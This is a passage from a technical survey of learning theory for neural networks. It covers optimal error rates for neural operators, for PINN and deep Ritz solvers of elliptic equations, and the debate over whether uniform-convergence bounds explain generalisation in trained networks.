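Grohs and colleagues also extend the limit to neural operators, which are networks whose input is itself a function. The input might be the initial temperature along a rod, and the output the temperature an hour later. A sample is one input function together with its output, often from an expensive simulation. The input has infinitely many dimensions, so the $1/d$ in the exponent disappears. The $L^p$ error, averaged over a distribution of input functions that varies in infinitely many directions, cannot fall faster than $n^{-1/p}$, however quickly larger operators approximate the target. For $p = 2$, a million noise-free simulations therefore guarantee an error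 of order 0.001 at best. For the uniform error over a compact set of inputs, no rate $n^{-a}$ with $a > 0$ is achievable. The results cover DeepONets, which combine one network for the input function with another for the output location, and operators built from integral kernels, including the Fourier neural operator.

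## What happens when networks are trained to solve differential equations?

Researchers have tried most of the methods from the earlier sections on one applied problem: training a neural network to solve a differential equation. A standard test case is

$$-\Delta u + w\,u = f \ \text{ in } [0,1]^d, \qquad u = 0 \ \text{ on the boundary}.$$

Here $\Delta u$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $u$ in each coordinate, $w$ is a known positive function, and $f$ is a source term. Physicists call this the static Schrödinger equation. With $w = 0$ it becomes the Poisson equation, which describes, for example, the steady temperature $u$ that a heat source $f$ produces. The learner receives the values of $f$ at $n$ random points and must find $u$ without seeing any of its values. We again report squared errors until we come to exact data.

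### Two training objectives

A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, minimises the average squared residual of the equation at the sample points:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(-\Delta u(X_i) + w(X_i)u(X_i) - f(X_i)\big)^2 .$$

This is ordinary least squares, with the function $-\Delta u + wu$ fitted to samples of $f$.

The deep Ritz method instead uses the fact that the true solution $u^*$ minimises the energy

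$$E(u) = \int \Big(\tfrac12|\nabla u|^2 + \tfrac12 w u^2 - f u\Big)\,dx ,$$

where $\nabla u$ is the gradient. It replaces the integral with an average over the sample points. This needs only first derivatives of the network, but not every equation has such an energy.

To see how the energy measures error, write $u = u^* + v$. Because $u^*$ solves the equation, the terms that are linear in $v$ cancel, which leaves

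$$E(u) - E(u^*) = \tfrac12\int \big(|\nabla v|^2 + w v^2\big)\,dx .$$

If $w$ is bounded and stays away from zero, the right-hand side is comparable to the squared $H^1$ distance, which is the mean square of $v$ plus that of its gradient. Under further conditions on $w$, the PINN loss is comparable to the squared $H^2$ distance, which also counts second derivatives. The two methods therefore use different error measures, so their rates can't be compared directly.

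### Global and localised bounds

The first bounds, from 2021, used global Rademacher complexity. Suppose the solution has $s$ derivatives and the network has $N$ parameters. The squared approximation error is of order $N^{-(2s-2)/d}$ in $H^1$ and $N^{-(2s-4)/d}$ in $H^2$, because each derivative included in the norm reduces the available smoothness by one. Balancing these against a global estimation error of order $\sqrt{N/n}$ gives the early rates.

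Lu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning For Elliptic PDEs*, replaced $\sqrt{N/n}$ with $N/n by localising. The energy identity above provides the variance condition that localisation needs. The only change from regression is that the ball around $u^*$ is defined by the $H^1$ or $H^2$ norm instead of the $L^2$ norm. The ball's complexity is of order $\sqrt{rN/n}$ up to logarithms, so the fixed point is $N/n$. The constants are again large, as the proof multiplies the fixed point by $2^{14} = 16{,}384$.

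They also proved lower bounds for noisy values of $f$. The table gives all the rates, up to logarithms. The numbers in brackets are the values for $d = 3$, $s = 4$ and a million samples, ignoring constants.

| Method and error | Global bound | Localised bound | Lower bound for any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ritz, squared $H^1$ | $n^{-\frac{2s-2}{d+4s-4}}$ (0.0040) | $n^{-\frac{2s-2}{d+2s-2}}$ (0.00010) | $n^{-\frac{2s-2}{d+2s-4}}$ (0.0000072) |
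| PINN, squared $H^2$ | $n^{-\frac{2s-4}{d+4s-8}}$ (0.0066) | $n^{-\frac{2s-4}{d+2s-4}}$ (0.00037) | $n^{-\frac{2s-4}{d+2s-4}}$ (0.00037) |

The PINN rate is the standard regression rate for a function with $s-2$ derivatives, which is the smoothness of $f$. It matches the lower bound up to a factor of $\log n$.

The lower bounds use the same bumps as in regression, here added to $u$ with height about $m^{-s}$ in some of $m^d$ cells. The samples are of $f$ only, where each bump has height about $m^{-(s-2)}$ because of the two derivatives. The data are insufficient to identify the pattern of bumps once $n\,m^{-(2s-4)}$ falls to about $m^d$, which gives $m = n^{1/(d+2s-4)}$. The undetected bumps contribute $m^{-(2s-2)}$ to the squared $H^1$ error and $m^{-(2s-4)}$ to the squared $H^2$ error. The $H^1$ exponent is unusual in having $2s-2$ in the numerator but $d+2s-4$ in the denominator, because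 the samples contain second derivatives of $u$ while the error counts only first derivatives.

### Why sampling the energy loses accuracy

For the deep Ritz method, a gap remains between the localised bound and the lower bound. A one-dimensional example shows where it comes from. Take $w = 0$ and $f(x) = \pi^2\sin(\pi x)$, so that the solution is $\sin(\pi x)$, and let the candidates be the functions $c\sin(\pi x)$. The data are exact. A PINN finds $c = 1$ from a single sample point inside the interval, because the residual there is zero only for the true solution. The deep Ritz method minimises

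$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \Big(\tfrac12c^2\pi^2\cos^2(\pi X_i) - c\,\pi^2\sin^2(\pi X_i)\Big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{\sum_i \sin^2(\pi X_i)}{\sum_i\cos^2(\pi X_i)} .$$

The two sums are equal only on average. With 10,000 samples, $c$ is typically wrong by 1.4%. Computing the gradient term exactly would halve this error.

The gradient term matters more when there are many candidates. Lu and colleagues analyse sums of waves with frequencies up to $\xi$. There are about $\xi^d$ such waves. For the Poisson equation, one could estimate each Fourier coefficient of $f$ from the samples, with variance of order $1/n$, and then solve the equation exactly. Solving divides the coefficient at frequency $k$ by $k^2$, and taking the gradient multiplies it by $k$, so the error in that coefficient contributes about $1/(k^2n)$ to the squared $H^1$ error. For $d \ge 3$, these contributions add up to about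 $\xi^{d-2}/n$. Balancing this total against the squared approximation error $\xi^{-(2s-2)}$ gives exactly the rate in the lower bound.

The deep Ritz method also has to estimate the energy of the waves and of their interactions from the same samples. This adds an error of order $\xi^d/n$, which is $\xi^2$ times larger than the other sampling error. Balancing it against the approximation error gives the slower rate.

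Averaging the gradient term over a larger, separate set of points fixes this. The gradient term does not contain $f$, so the extra points require no new data. The larger set needs at least about $n^{2/(d+2s-4)}$ times as many points, which comes to 52 million points in total in the example with a million samples.

The evidence that the original method is suboptimal is weaker than the table suggests. Lu and colleagues conjecture from the wave calculation that their upper bound for the method is tight, but they do not prove a matching lower bound. The upper bound also assumes exact values of $f$, whereas the lower bound it is compared with is for noisy values. They prove that the modified method is optimal only for sums of waves. For neural networks, their bound is the same for both methods, because the number of parameters is too crude a measure of the complexity of a network's gradient.

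### Scaling experiments

Lu and colleagues compared the two Ritz methods on a two-dimensional problem with $w = 1$. They used sums of waves and designed the solution to have $s = 4$. In the median of five runs, the modified method's error fell faster as $n$ grew.

They then trained deep Ritz networks in 5 to 10 dimensions on between 20 and 10,240 points, with two runs per setting. The loss fell roughly like $n^{-1/(d+2)}$. Using 512 times as many points therefore divided the loss by about 2.4 in five dimensions and 1.7 in ten. The exponent depends on dimension in the form the theory predicts, but it is much smaller than the $6/(d+6)$ that the localised bound gives for $s = 4$.

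Simple solutions were much easier to learn. For the ten-dimensional polynomial $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + \dots + x_9x_{10}$, the measured exponent was 0.498, compared with 1/12 for the harder solution in ten dimensions. When the solution was itself a randomly initialised network, the exponent was 0.507. The theorems bound the error for the worst solution with $s$ derivatives, so they do not predict these differences.

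### Boundary conditions and wide networks

Lu and colleagues assume that every network in the class is exactly zero on the boundary, which is difficult to arrange in practice. Xu, Li and Huang (2025) remove this assumption in *Refined Generalization Analysis of the Deep Ritz Method and Physics-Informed Neural Networks*. For the deep Ritz method, they study the Neumann condition, under which the slope of $u$ across the boundary is zero. The minimiser of the energy satisfies this condition automatically, so the networks need no constraint.

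This creates a new difficulty for the Poisson equation, because its solution is then unique only up to a constant. The energy includes the term $(\int u)^2$ to fix the constant. The square of the sample average overestimates this term on average by the variance of $u(X)$ divided by $n$. With this term, the training loss is no longer an average of independent terms, so the standard localisation theorem does not apply. Xu and colleagues give a separate localised proof that yields the same Ritz rate as before, up to a factor of $(\log n)^6$, so the gap to the lower bound remains.

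For PINNs, the loss also includes the average squared error on the boundary, and the analysis treats the interior and the boundary as two learning tasks that share one network. The analysis doesn't require the loss to be strongly convex. With exact data, the loss is zero at the solution, which allows a fast rate for the same reason as in regression without noise.

They also treat solutions that are Barron functions, the mixtures of waves from the previous section. For the deep Ritz method with $N$ ReLU neurons, the squared $H^1$ error is at most of order

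$$\frac{Nd\log n}{n} + N^{-1-\frac{2}{3d}}, \qquad\text{and the best } N \text{ gives}\qquad \Big(\frac dn\Big)^{\frac{3d+2}{6d+2}}\log n .$$

An earlier analysis had a rate of $n^{-1/3}$, the same as we get by balancing $\sqrt{N/n}$ against $1/N$. In five dimensions with a million samples, the earlier bound is 0.01 and the bound from Xu and colleagues is 0.0015, ignoring constants and logarithms. Because the total weight of these networks is bounded, Xu and colleagues also prove that their exponent in $n$ holds for networks of any larger width, although the constant then grows like $d^{3/2}$.

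Each of these proofs needs an argument suited to its own equation and loss. This is one reason global bounds are still used for equation solvers, as in the $n^{-1/2}$ bound of Liu, Mao and Xu from 2025. A global proof needs only a bounded loss with bounded slope and a complexity bound for the networks and their derivatives. Localisation also needs the variance condition, which a short calculation proves for the linear equations above. For a non-linear equation, the energy may not be convex, and the condition can be hard to prove. Lu and colleagues say that their technique extends to non-linear equations, but their theorems cover only the linear equation.

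### The best possible error with exact data

When $f$ is a formula or the output of a program, its values contain no noise. In *Convergence and error control of consistent PINNs for elliptic PDEs*, Bonito, DeVore and colleagues (2024) therefore treat the sample values as exact and ask how well they determine $u$, as in optimal recovery. They study $-\Delta u = f$ on the unit cube with boundary values $u = g$, sampling both $f$ and $g$. From here on, errors are unsquared $H^1$ distances.

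Their starting point is a classical estimate. For any candidate $v$, up to constant factors in both directions,

$$\|u-v\|_{H^1} \;\approx\; \|f+\Delta v\|_{H^{-1}} + \|g-v\|_{H^{1/2}(\text{boundary})} .$$

Of the two norms on the right, the $H^{-1}$ norm multiplies the size of a wave of frequency $k$ by roughly $1/k$, and the $H^{1/2}$ norm multiplies it by roughly $\sqrt k$.

Suppose that $f$ has $s_f$ derivatives and that $g$ is the restriction to the boundary of a function with $s_g$ derivatives on the cube, with both functions smooth enough to be continuous. For $d \ge 3$, Bonito and colleagues prove that the best worst-case error with $n$ samples in total is of order

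$$n^{-\min\left(\frac{s_f}{d},\; \frac{s_g-1}{d-1}\right)} .$$

In three dimensions with $s_f = 2$ and $s_g = 3$, the interior determines the rate, and the error at a million samples is 0.0001, ignoring constants. With $s_g = 2$, the boundary determines the rate, and the error is 0.001. The rate is not an advantage of neural networks, because a finite element method can also attain it. It is enough to put half the samples on a regular grid in the cube and half on the boundary, interpolate $f$ and $g$ by piecewise polynomials, and solve the resulting equation with sufficiently fine finite elements.

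If the solution $u$ has four derivatives, $f$ has two. If $u$ is also zero on the boundary and $d = 3$, the smallest possible error at a million samples is about 0.0001 for exact data and 0.0027 for noisy data (the square root of the value in the table). The localised deep Ritz bound gives 0.01, even though it was proved for exact data. Ignoring constants, this is about 100 times the smallest possible error for exact data.

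### Why a small PINN loss can hide a large error

The usual PINN loss adds the root mean square of the residual to the root mean square of the boundary error. The second term is too weak, because it ignores how fast the boundary error oscillates. Suppose that on the unit square the candidate differs from the solution by

$$v - u = \varepsilon\,\sin(kx)\,e^{-ky},$$

with $k$ a large multiple of $\pi$. This difference has $\Delta(v-u) = 0$, so the residual is zero everywhere, and the boundary error never exceeds $\varepsilon$. But the gradient has size $\varepsilon k$ in a layer of width about $1/k$ next to the bottom edge, which makes the $H^1$ error about $\varepsilon\sqrt{k/2}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $k \approx 10{,}000$, the loss is at most 0.01 and the error is 0.7.

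Bonito and colleagues replace the loss with one whose terms bound the right norms. Let $z_1,\dots,z_{n_b}$ be the boundary points, $x_1,\dots,x_{n_i}$ the interior points, and $r_j = g(z_j) - v(z_j)$. For $d \ge 3$ their loss is

$$\mathcal L^*(v) = \Big[\frac1{n_i}\sum_{i}|f(x_i)+\Delta v(x_i)|^\gamma\Big]^{1/\gamma} + \Big[\frac1{n_b^2}\sum_{i\ne j}\frac{|r_i-r_j|^2}{|z_i-z_j|^d}\Big]^{1/2} + \Big[\frac1{n_b}\sum_j r_j^2\Big]^{1/2}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{2d}{d+2}.$$

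The double sum is a discrete version of the $H^{1/2}$ norm, and it is large when nearby boundary points have very different errors. The exponent $\gamma$ is 1.2 in three dimensions, and it is the smallest for which the first term can control the $H^{-1}$ norm. They prove that, up to a constant factor, every candidate $v$ satisfies

$$\|u-v\|_{H^1} \lesssim \mathcal L^*(v) + (1+\|v\|_{\mathcal U})\,R_n ,$$

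where $R_n$ is the error of optimal recovery for the given numbers of points and $\|v\|_{\mathcal U}$ measures the smoothness of $\Delta v$ and of the boundary values of $v$. The smoothness term accounts for spikes between the samples.

Minimising $\mathcal L^*$ over networks with $\|v\|_{\mathcal U}$ below a fixed limit gives an error of the optimal order if these networks approximate the solution well enough. Bonito and colleagues conjecture that deep networks can approximate well under such a limit. They know of no algorithm guaranteed to find the minimiser.

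A simpler correction keeps the ordinary squared loss but multiplies its boundary term by $n_b^{1/(d-1)}$. This factor is roughly the highest frequency that the boundary points can resolve, so it covers the worst case in the example above. The usual loss and the corrected ones are equally good unless training leaves some error on the data.

### A numerical comparison

Bonito and colleagues tested four losses on the two-dimensional equation, using the same training algorithm and small networks with three hidden layers of 5 to 15 neurons. The table gives the relative $H^1$ error on the finest grid in each experiment.

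| Solution | Grid points | Usual loss | Usual loss, boundary reweighted | $\mathcal L^*$ with $\gamma = 1.1$ | $\mathcal L^*$ with squared residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very smooth, $f = 0$ | 400 | 0.41% | 0.086% | 0.22% | 0.33% |
| Oscillating | 400 | 2.3% | 0.88% | 1.5% | 0.75% |
| Limited smoothness | 1,600 | 6.1% | 1.2% | 11.1% | 1.4% |

Reweighting the boundary term reduced the error by a factor of 2.6 to 5. The loss with $\gamma = 1.1$, which follows the theory most closely, was the worst of the four on the least smooth solution. Bonito and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of optimising a non-smooth norm and recommend one of the two losses with squared residuals and a corrected boundary term.

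The results on coarser grids are less consistent. With 100 grid points on the least smooth problem, $\mathcal L^*$ with squared residuals had an error of 18.9%, compared with 8.4% for the usual loss. On the oscillating problem with 25 points, training reduced the usual loss to about $10^{-7}$, but the error was 26%, and the other three losses did little better. Those 25 samples contain too little information for any choice of loss to fix this. The final loss values also varied widely between settings, and Bonito and colleagues take this as a sign that the optimisation method strongly affects the accuracy.

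## Do these rates describe networks as they are trained?

The optimal rates only partly describe networks as people train them, because they hold for an idealised learner that differs from ordinary training in several ways. For some networks trained by gradient descent, no uniform bound on the gap between training and test error is informative, whichever function class it uses.

### What the theorems take for granted

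The theorems that give least squares an optimal rate over neural networks rest on these assumptions:

- Training finds the exact minimum. A small shortfall does little harm: in the proof for finite classes, a training loss $\tau$ above the minimum adds at most $2\tau$ to the error bound. But for the variation space in five dimensions with a million samples, the rate is 0.0002, so $\tau$ must be about 0.0001 or less. With noise of variance 1, the training loss itself is about 1, so gradient descent would have to come within about 0.01% of a global minimum whose value nobody knows.
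- The learner knows how smooth the target is. The best weight limit $M$ depends on this, just as the best number of neurons does. For functions of three variables and 100,000 samples, it is 100 if the slope is at most 1, but about 5 if there are two bounded derivatives. Using 5 for the rougher functions raises the error bound from 0.01 to 0.19, ignoring constants.
- The network is wide enough, and its weights stay within the limit.
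- The constants are moderate. In high dimension they matter more than the exponent. For example, the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset have 784 pixels. With 60,000 samples in 784 dimensions, the optimal rate for the variation space is only 1% smaller than the global Rademacher rate.

### Weight norms that grow with the data

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) measured how the weights of trained networks change with the sample size. They trained networks of depth 5, with 1,024 neurons per layer, on MNIST, and stopped when the network classified 99% of the training images correctly by a margin of at least 10.

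The test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$. The distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least like $n^{0.4}$, and the product of the layers' spectral norms grew like $n$. Both quantities appear in the numerator of well-known margin bounds, which therefore grew at least like $n^{0.68}$. With ten times as much data, the test error was 2.7 times smaller and the bounds were at least 4.8 times larger. These runs used a batch size of one, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

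Growing weights would also affect the bounds for regression. If the total weight $M$ of a one-hidden-layer network grows like $n^c$, the global estimate $M/\sqrt n$ shrinks only when $c < 1/2$. The localised estimate, $M^{2d/(2d+3)}n^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}$, shrinks when $c < \frac12 + \frac{3}{2d}$. This threshold is 0.8 in five dimensions but only 0.502 in 784. Bounding the weights prevents this growth, but ordinary training often doesn't bound them.

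### A class that contains only good classifiers

Choosing a smaller class does not always repair the bounds. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a classification problem in which the bounds fail even for the smallest possible class.

The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each input has two parts. The first is $2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$, so the label can be read from it. The second is Gaussian noise in $D$ dimensions with variance $32/D$ in each, so its squared length is about 32. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step, which sets its weights to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

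On a new input, the part that reveals the label contributes $2nu \cdot 2yu = 4y$ to the output, and the noise contributes a random term with standard deviation $32\sqrt{n/D}$. If $n = 10{,}000$ and $D$ is ten million, this standard deviation is about 1, and the classifier is wrong on about 4 inputs in 100,000. On a training input, the weights already contain a copy of the input's noise, which adds about $32y$. The total is then about $36y$, and the training error is zero.

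If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training input and keep the labels, the classifier's output becomes about $4y - 32y = -28y$, so it gets all 10,000 reversed inputs wrong. Yet the reversed sample is exactly as likely as the original, because the noise is symmetric.

A uniform bound may ignore a small share of samples, but it must hold for every classifier that training produces from the rest. Reversed samples are as likely as the originals, so many pairs remain in which neither sample is ignored. For such a pair, the classifier trained on the original has a test error near zero but misclassifies every point in the reversed sample. The uniform gap is therefore at least $1-\epsilon$, even if every classifier in the class has a test error of at most $\epsilon$.

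The Rademacher bound for linear classifiers has the same problem. Up to a constant, it is the length of the weight vector times the length of the inputs, divided by the margin times $\sqrt n$. Here the bound is about $6\sqrt n \cdot 5.7/(36\sqrt n) \approx 0.94$ at every sample size.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 neurons, trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell like $n^{-1/2}$ as the number of training samples $n$ grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. But when they moved each training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every point.

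The result covers only two-sided bounds, which bound the absolute gap, but nearly all existing techniques give bounds of this kind. It leaves open whether uniform bounds work for networks trained with weight decay. It also does not contradict the localised theorems for regression, which bound the excess risk of least squares under a weight limit or penalty.

By a classical theorem, a class is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that, even so, uniform convergence can fail to explain why one algorithm does well on one distribution.

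### A uniform bound for a nearby predictor

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that a uniform bound can still help if we apply it to a different predictor. For any substitute $g$, which may depend on the data,

$$\mathbb E\big[L(\hat f_n) - L_n(\hat f_n)\big] = \mathbb E\big[L(\hat f_n) - L(g)\big] + \mathbb E\big[L(g) - L_n(g)\big] + \mathbb E\big[L_n(g) - L_n(\hat f_n)\big].$$

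The uniform bound is needed only for the middle term. The substitute should behave much like $\hat f_n$ but depend less on the details of the sample.

In one of their examples, we can take the inputs to be strings of 40 random bits, labelled by whether at most 20 of them are 1. The learned classifier is wrong only on the opposites of the training inputs, which have every bit flipped. With 10,000 samples, its error is at most $10{,}000/2^{40}$, or about one in 100 million. But a sample made of those opposites is as likely as the original, and the classifier gets almost all of it wrong, so the uniform gap is nearly 1.

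They construct the substitute by redrawing the first $k$ bits of each training input at random and averaging the resulting classifiers. This leaves the expected test error unchanged. The error on the opposite sample drops to about $2^{-k}$, because the redrawn bits rarely match the originals. Their bound on the gap is 0.07 for $k = 20$ and 0.00005 for $k = 30$.

The method's weakness is that someone has to find a good substitute. Negrea and colleagues point out that the formula becomes a tautology if the substitute is $\hat f_n$ itself or ignores the sample. They knew which information to discard in their example because they had designed the classifier, but nobody has an equally explicit description of what a network trained on images has memorised.

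### Fitting noisy outputs exactly

A network with enough parameters can interpolate, meaning that it matches every training output, including the noise. Its training error is then zero, but its test error is at least the noise variance $V^2$, so the gap between them stays at least $V^2$ however large the sample. The excess risk can still be small.

For example, suppose we fit a linear regression with $n = 10{,}000$ and noise of variance 1, where the target equals the first input coordinate, which also has variance 1. The inputs also have ten million weak coordinates, each with variance 0.00001. Among all linear functions that fit the data exactly, we choose the one with the smallest weights.

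The weak coordinates have a total variance of 100 and give each training input an almost unique pattern, which the fit uses to absorb the noise. On a new input, they add an error of only about $n/D = 0.001$, where $D$ is the number of weak coordinates. The strong coordinate is fitted as if by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on squared weights) with a penalty of 100. Shrinking its weight adds an error of about 0.0001, and the noise in its estimate adds another 0.0001. The excess risk is therefore about 0.0012, although the training error is exactly zero.

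Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler found general conditions for this in 2019. Roughly, the data must have far fewer than $n$ strong directions, and far more than $n$ weak ones whose total variance is small compared with $n$.

For problems of this kind, Negrea and colleagues proved that any class containing the learned predictor with probability above 2/3 has a uniform gap that stays above $1.5V^2$ in the limit. Such a bound can therefore show at best that the test error is at most $1.5V^2$, when the true value tends to $V^2$. They instead replace the learned predictor with the smallest-weight function that fits the outputs without their noise. This function's training error is the average squared noise, about $V^2$, and its uniform gap tends to zero. The difference between its test error and the learned predictor's also tends to zero, so the learned predictor's test error tends to $V^2$.

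In low dimension, interpolating noisy data can leave an error that more samples don't remove. Suppose we join noisy points in one dimension by straight lines. At a fraction $t$ of the way between two neighbours, the error due to noise is $(1-t)\eta_i + t\,\eta_{i+1}$, which has variance $((1-t)^2+t^2)V^2$. This variance averages $\tfrac23V^2$ over the interval, however many samples there are.

The localised bound is consistent with this. Neighbouring points are about $2/n$ apart, so the lines joining them have slopes of order $n$, and about $n$ corners give a total weight $M$ of order $n^2$. The bound $M^{2/5}n^{-4/5}$ is therefore of order 1. The optimal-rate theorems use a weight limit too small for the network to fit the noise, so they don't apply to networks that interpolate it.

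### Comparing families of bounds with experiments

Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, judged the main families of bounds by seven requirements. A good bound should change correctly with the difficulty of the data, the sample size, the architecture and the optimiser. It should also be numerically close to the true error, easy to compute and rigorous.

They concluded that Rademacher bounds for neural networks meet only the last two. One reason is that the complexity of a network class depends on the inputs and not on the labels. Networks trained on random labels predict much worse than those trained on the true labels, but the complexity is the same. Margin bounds reflect the difficulty of the data, but most of them grow with width and depth.

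They proposed a bound that gives up the worst case over a class. The idea is easiest to see for a countable set of classifiers, where we fix a probability $P(f)$ for each one before seeing the data. A classifier with error $e$ fits all $n$ samples with probability $(1-e)^n \le e^{-en}$, where the base of the exponential is Euler's number. Allowing each $f$ a failure probability of $\delta P(f)$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ that fits the sample has

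$$\text{error of } f \;\le\; \frac{\log(1/P(f)) + \log(1/\delta)}{n} .$$

If $P(f) = e^{-500}$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the bound is about 0.05, whatever the size of the class. Their own version uses the marginal likelihood, which is the total prior probability of all functions that fit the training data. It is a one-sided bound for classifiers with zero training error, so Nagarajan and Kolter's argument does not apply to it.

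In over 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image datasets, this bound followed the effects of data difficulty, sample size and architecture, and was close enough to the true error to be informative. It did not capture the effects of width or the optimiser.

Ebtekar and colleagues write that it remains unclear whether uniform convergence explains the behaviour of practical networks. They cite negative results up to 2024 and positive ones, including 2024 bounds that are informative for large language models.

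### Rates for networks trained by gradient descent

Theorems about gradient descent need to control where training ends up. One approach uses very wide networks with a large initial scale, whose weights barely move during training. The network then behaves like a kernel method. This guarantees convergence, but the lower bound for linear methods also applies, so the network cannot reach the minimax rate for the variation space.

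Suzuki and Akiyama (2020), in *Benefit of deep learning with non-convex noisy gradient descent*, avoided this restriction by adding random noise to every gradient step and a penalty on the squared weights. They studied regression with bounded noise, where the target is a network with one hidden layer and infinitely many neurons whose contributions shrink at a known rate. After enough steps, the distribution of the weights is close to a Bayesian posterior, in which a network's probability depends on how well it fits the data and on a Gaussian prior. The excess risk of the trained network falls faster than $n^{-1/2}$.

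They also proved that the worst-case error of every linear method is at least of order

$$n^{-\frac{2b+d}{2b+2d}},$$

up to an arbitrarily small power of $n$, where $b$ depends on how fast the contributions shrink. For $b = 10$, the exponent is 0.75 in ten dimensions and 0.55 in a hundred. The trained network can converge faster than this, especially in high dimension.

Suzuki and Akiyama attribute the $n^{-1/2}$ rates in many other studies of trained networks to the use of global Rademacher complexity. However, the number of steps their own theorem requires could grow exponentially with the number of samples, and the theorem assumes smooth, bounded activation functions, which excludes the ReLU.

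*Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a result with a realistic running time for a narrower kind of target. The target is a polynomial in the projections of $d$ Gaussian inputs onto a fixed number of hidden directions. A network with one hidden layer learns it from about $d$ samples in about $d^2$ time, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of $d$. An earlier result for similar targets needed about $d^2$ samples. For $d = 10{,}000$, the number of samples falls from about $10^8$ to about $10^4$.

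Gradient descent trains the hidden layer first, then the output layer. Near the start, each neuron's weight vector changes as if it were repeatedly multiplied by a matrix computed from the data. This matrix has large eigenvalues along the hidden directions and smaller ones in other directions because the sample is limited. For example, if two hidden directions have eigenvalues 1 and 0.8, the other 10,000 directions have eigenvalue 0.4, and the initial weights are about equal in all of them, then after ten steps the second hidden direction has 0.11 of the strength of the first, while the other 10,000 together have about 0.01. After 50 steps, the second hidden direction has only 0.00001 of the strength of the first, so the network has lost it. Hidden-layer training therefore has to stop at an intermediate time.

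The theorem assumes exact outputs, a smooth activation function and a matrix with a nonzero eigenvalue for every hidden direction. The last condition excludes some targets for which the network must learn one direction before it can detect another. The theorem shows how many samples make the error small as $d$ grows, but not how fast the error falls with $n$ at fixed $d$. Neither this result nor that of Suzuki and Akiyama shows that ordinary gradient descent reaches the minimax rate for the variation space or for Hölder functions.

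### The complexity of a single training step

Rana, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in the Right Directions*, apply Rademacher complexity to the optimiser instead of the network class. They fix the current weights and consider the set $\mathcal U$ of updates that the optimiser could make from the next batch of $B$ examples. If $\zeta(Z)$ is the difference between the gradient on one example and the average gradient, their complexity is

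$$\mathbb E \sup_{u\in\mathcal U}\Big|\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^B \xi_i\,\zeta(Z_i)\cdot u\Big| .$$

By symmetrisation, twice this quantity bounds the expected sampling error of the gradient along the update the optimiser chooses, even though that update depends on the same batch. The set $\mathcal U$ differs between optimisers. For example, plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) follows the batch gradient, while Adam rescales each coordinate using past gradients.

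In a regression problem with three parameters, tested in six settings, the optimiser with the lower average complexity also had the lower average loss at 86.5% to 98.4% of the training steps, depending on the setting. But these settings were chosen in preliminary runs partly because the rankings by complexity and by loss agreed late in training, so the experiment is weak evidence that the complexity predicts the loss.

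They also fine-tuned a language model with 70 billion parameters, switching between the two optimisers according to a score based on the same idea. After 100 updates, the loss with switching was 1.087, compared with 1.167 for Adam and 1.294 for SGD. They ran five random seeds but reported no uncertainty intervals.

The complexity covers only one update at a fixed state, so it does not bound the excess risk of the trained network. The paper's one theorem about a whole training run assumes fresh examples at every step and a strong condition on the shape of the loss. With other constants fixed, the error it guarantees is of order the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, up to logarithmic factors. Older proofs that count parameters give a similar rate, which says little about over-parameterised networks.

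### Can a fixed class explain generalisation at all?

Ebtekar and colleagues take their point about underfitting further, and argue that no bound for a fixed class can explain why learning works. Their example uses functions from the numbers 0 to 18 to themselves, with arithmetic modulo 19. We observe that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Both $x$ and $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ fit these data, but at 0 the first gives 0 and the second gives 9.

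The first function belongs to the class of straight lines $a_1x + a_0$, and the second belongs to the class $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$. Each class has 361 members, so a bound based on class size is the same for both and gives no reason to prefer the straight line. Past experience with similar problems does not help either, since learning which class to use is itself a learning problem with the same difficulty.

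Their alternative is Solomonoff induction, which mixes the predictions of all possible computer programs and gives shorter programs more weight. In the standard mixture argument, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of a predictor with weight $w$ by at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits, whatever the data. For a 1,000-bit program with weight $2^{-1000}$, this is 1,000 bits, or 0.001 bits per prediction over a million predictions. Yang and Barron's mixture for the minimax rate works the same way but gives equal weight to every function in a cover of one chosen class. Ebtekar and colleagues also give the programs access to all the information the learner already has, so that a short program can use existing knowledge.

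However, no computer can run Solomonoff induction, and its constants can be large compared with those of specialised methods. The link to real networks is also preliminary. They cite, among other evidence, a proof that randomly drawn weights favour functions that much narrower networks can compute, but they leave open what this implies for practical training methods. Their argument therefore gives no error bound for a network trained by gradient descent.
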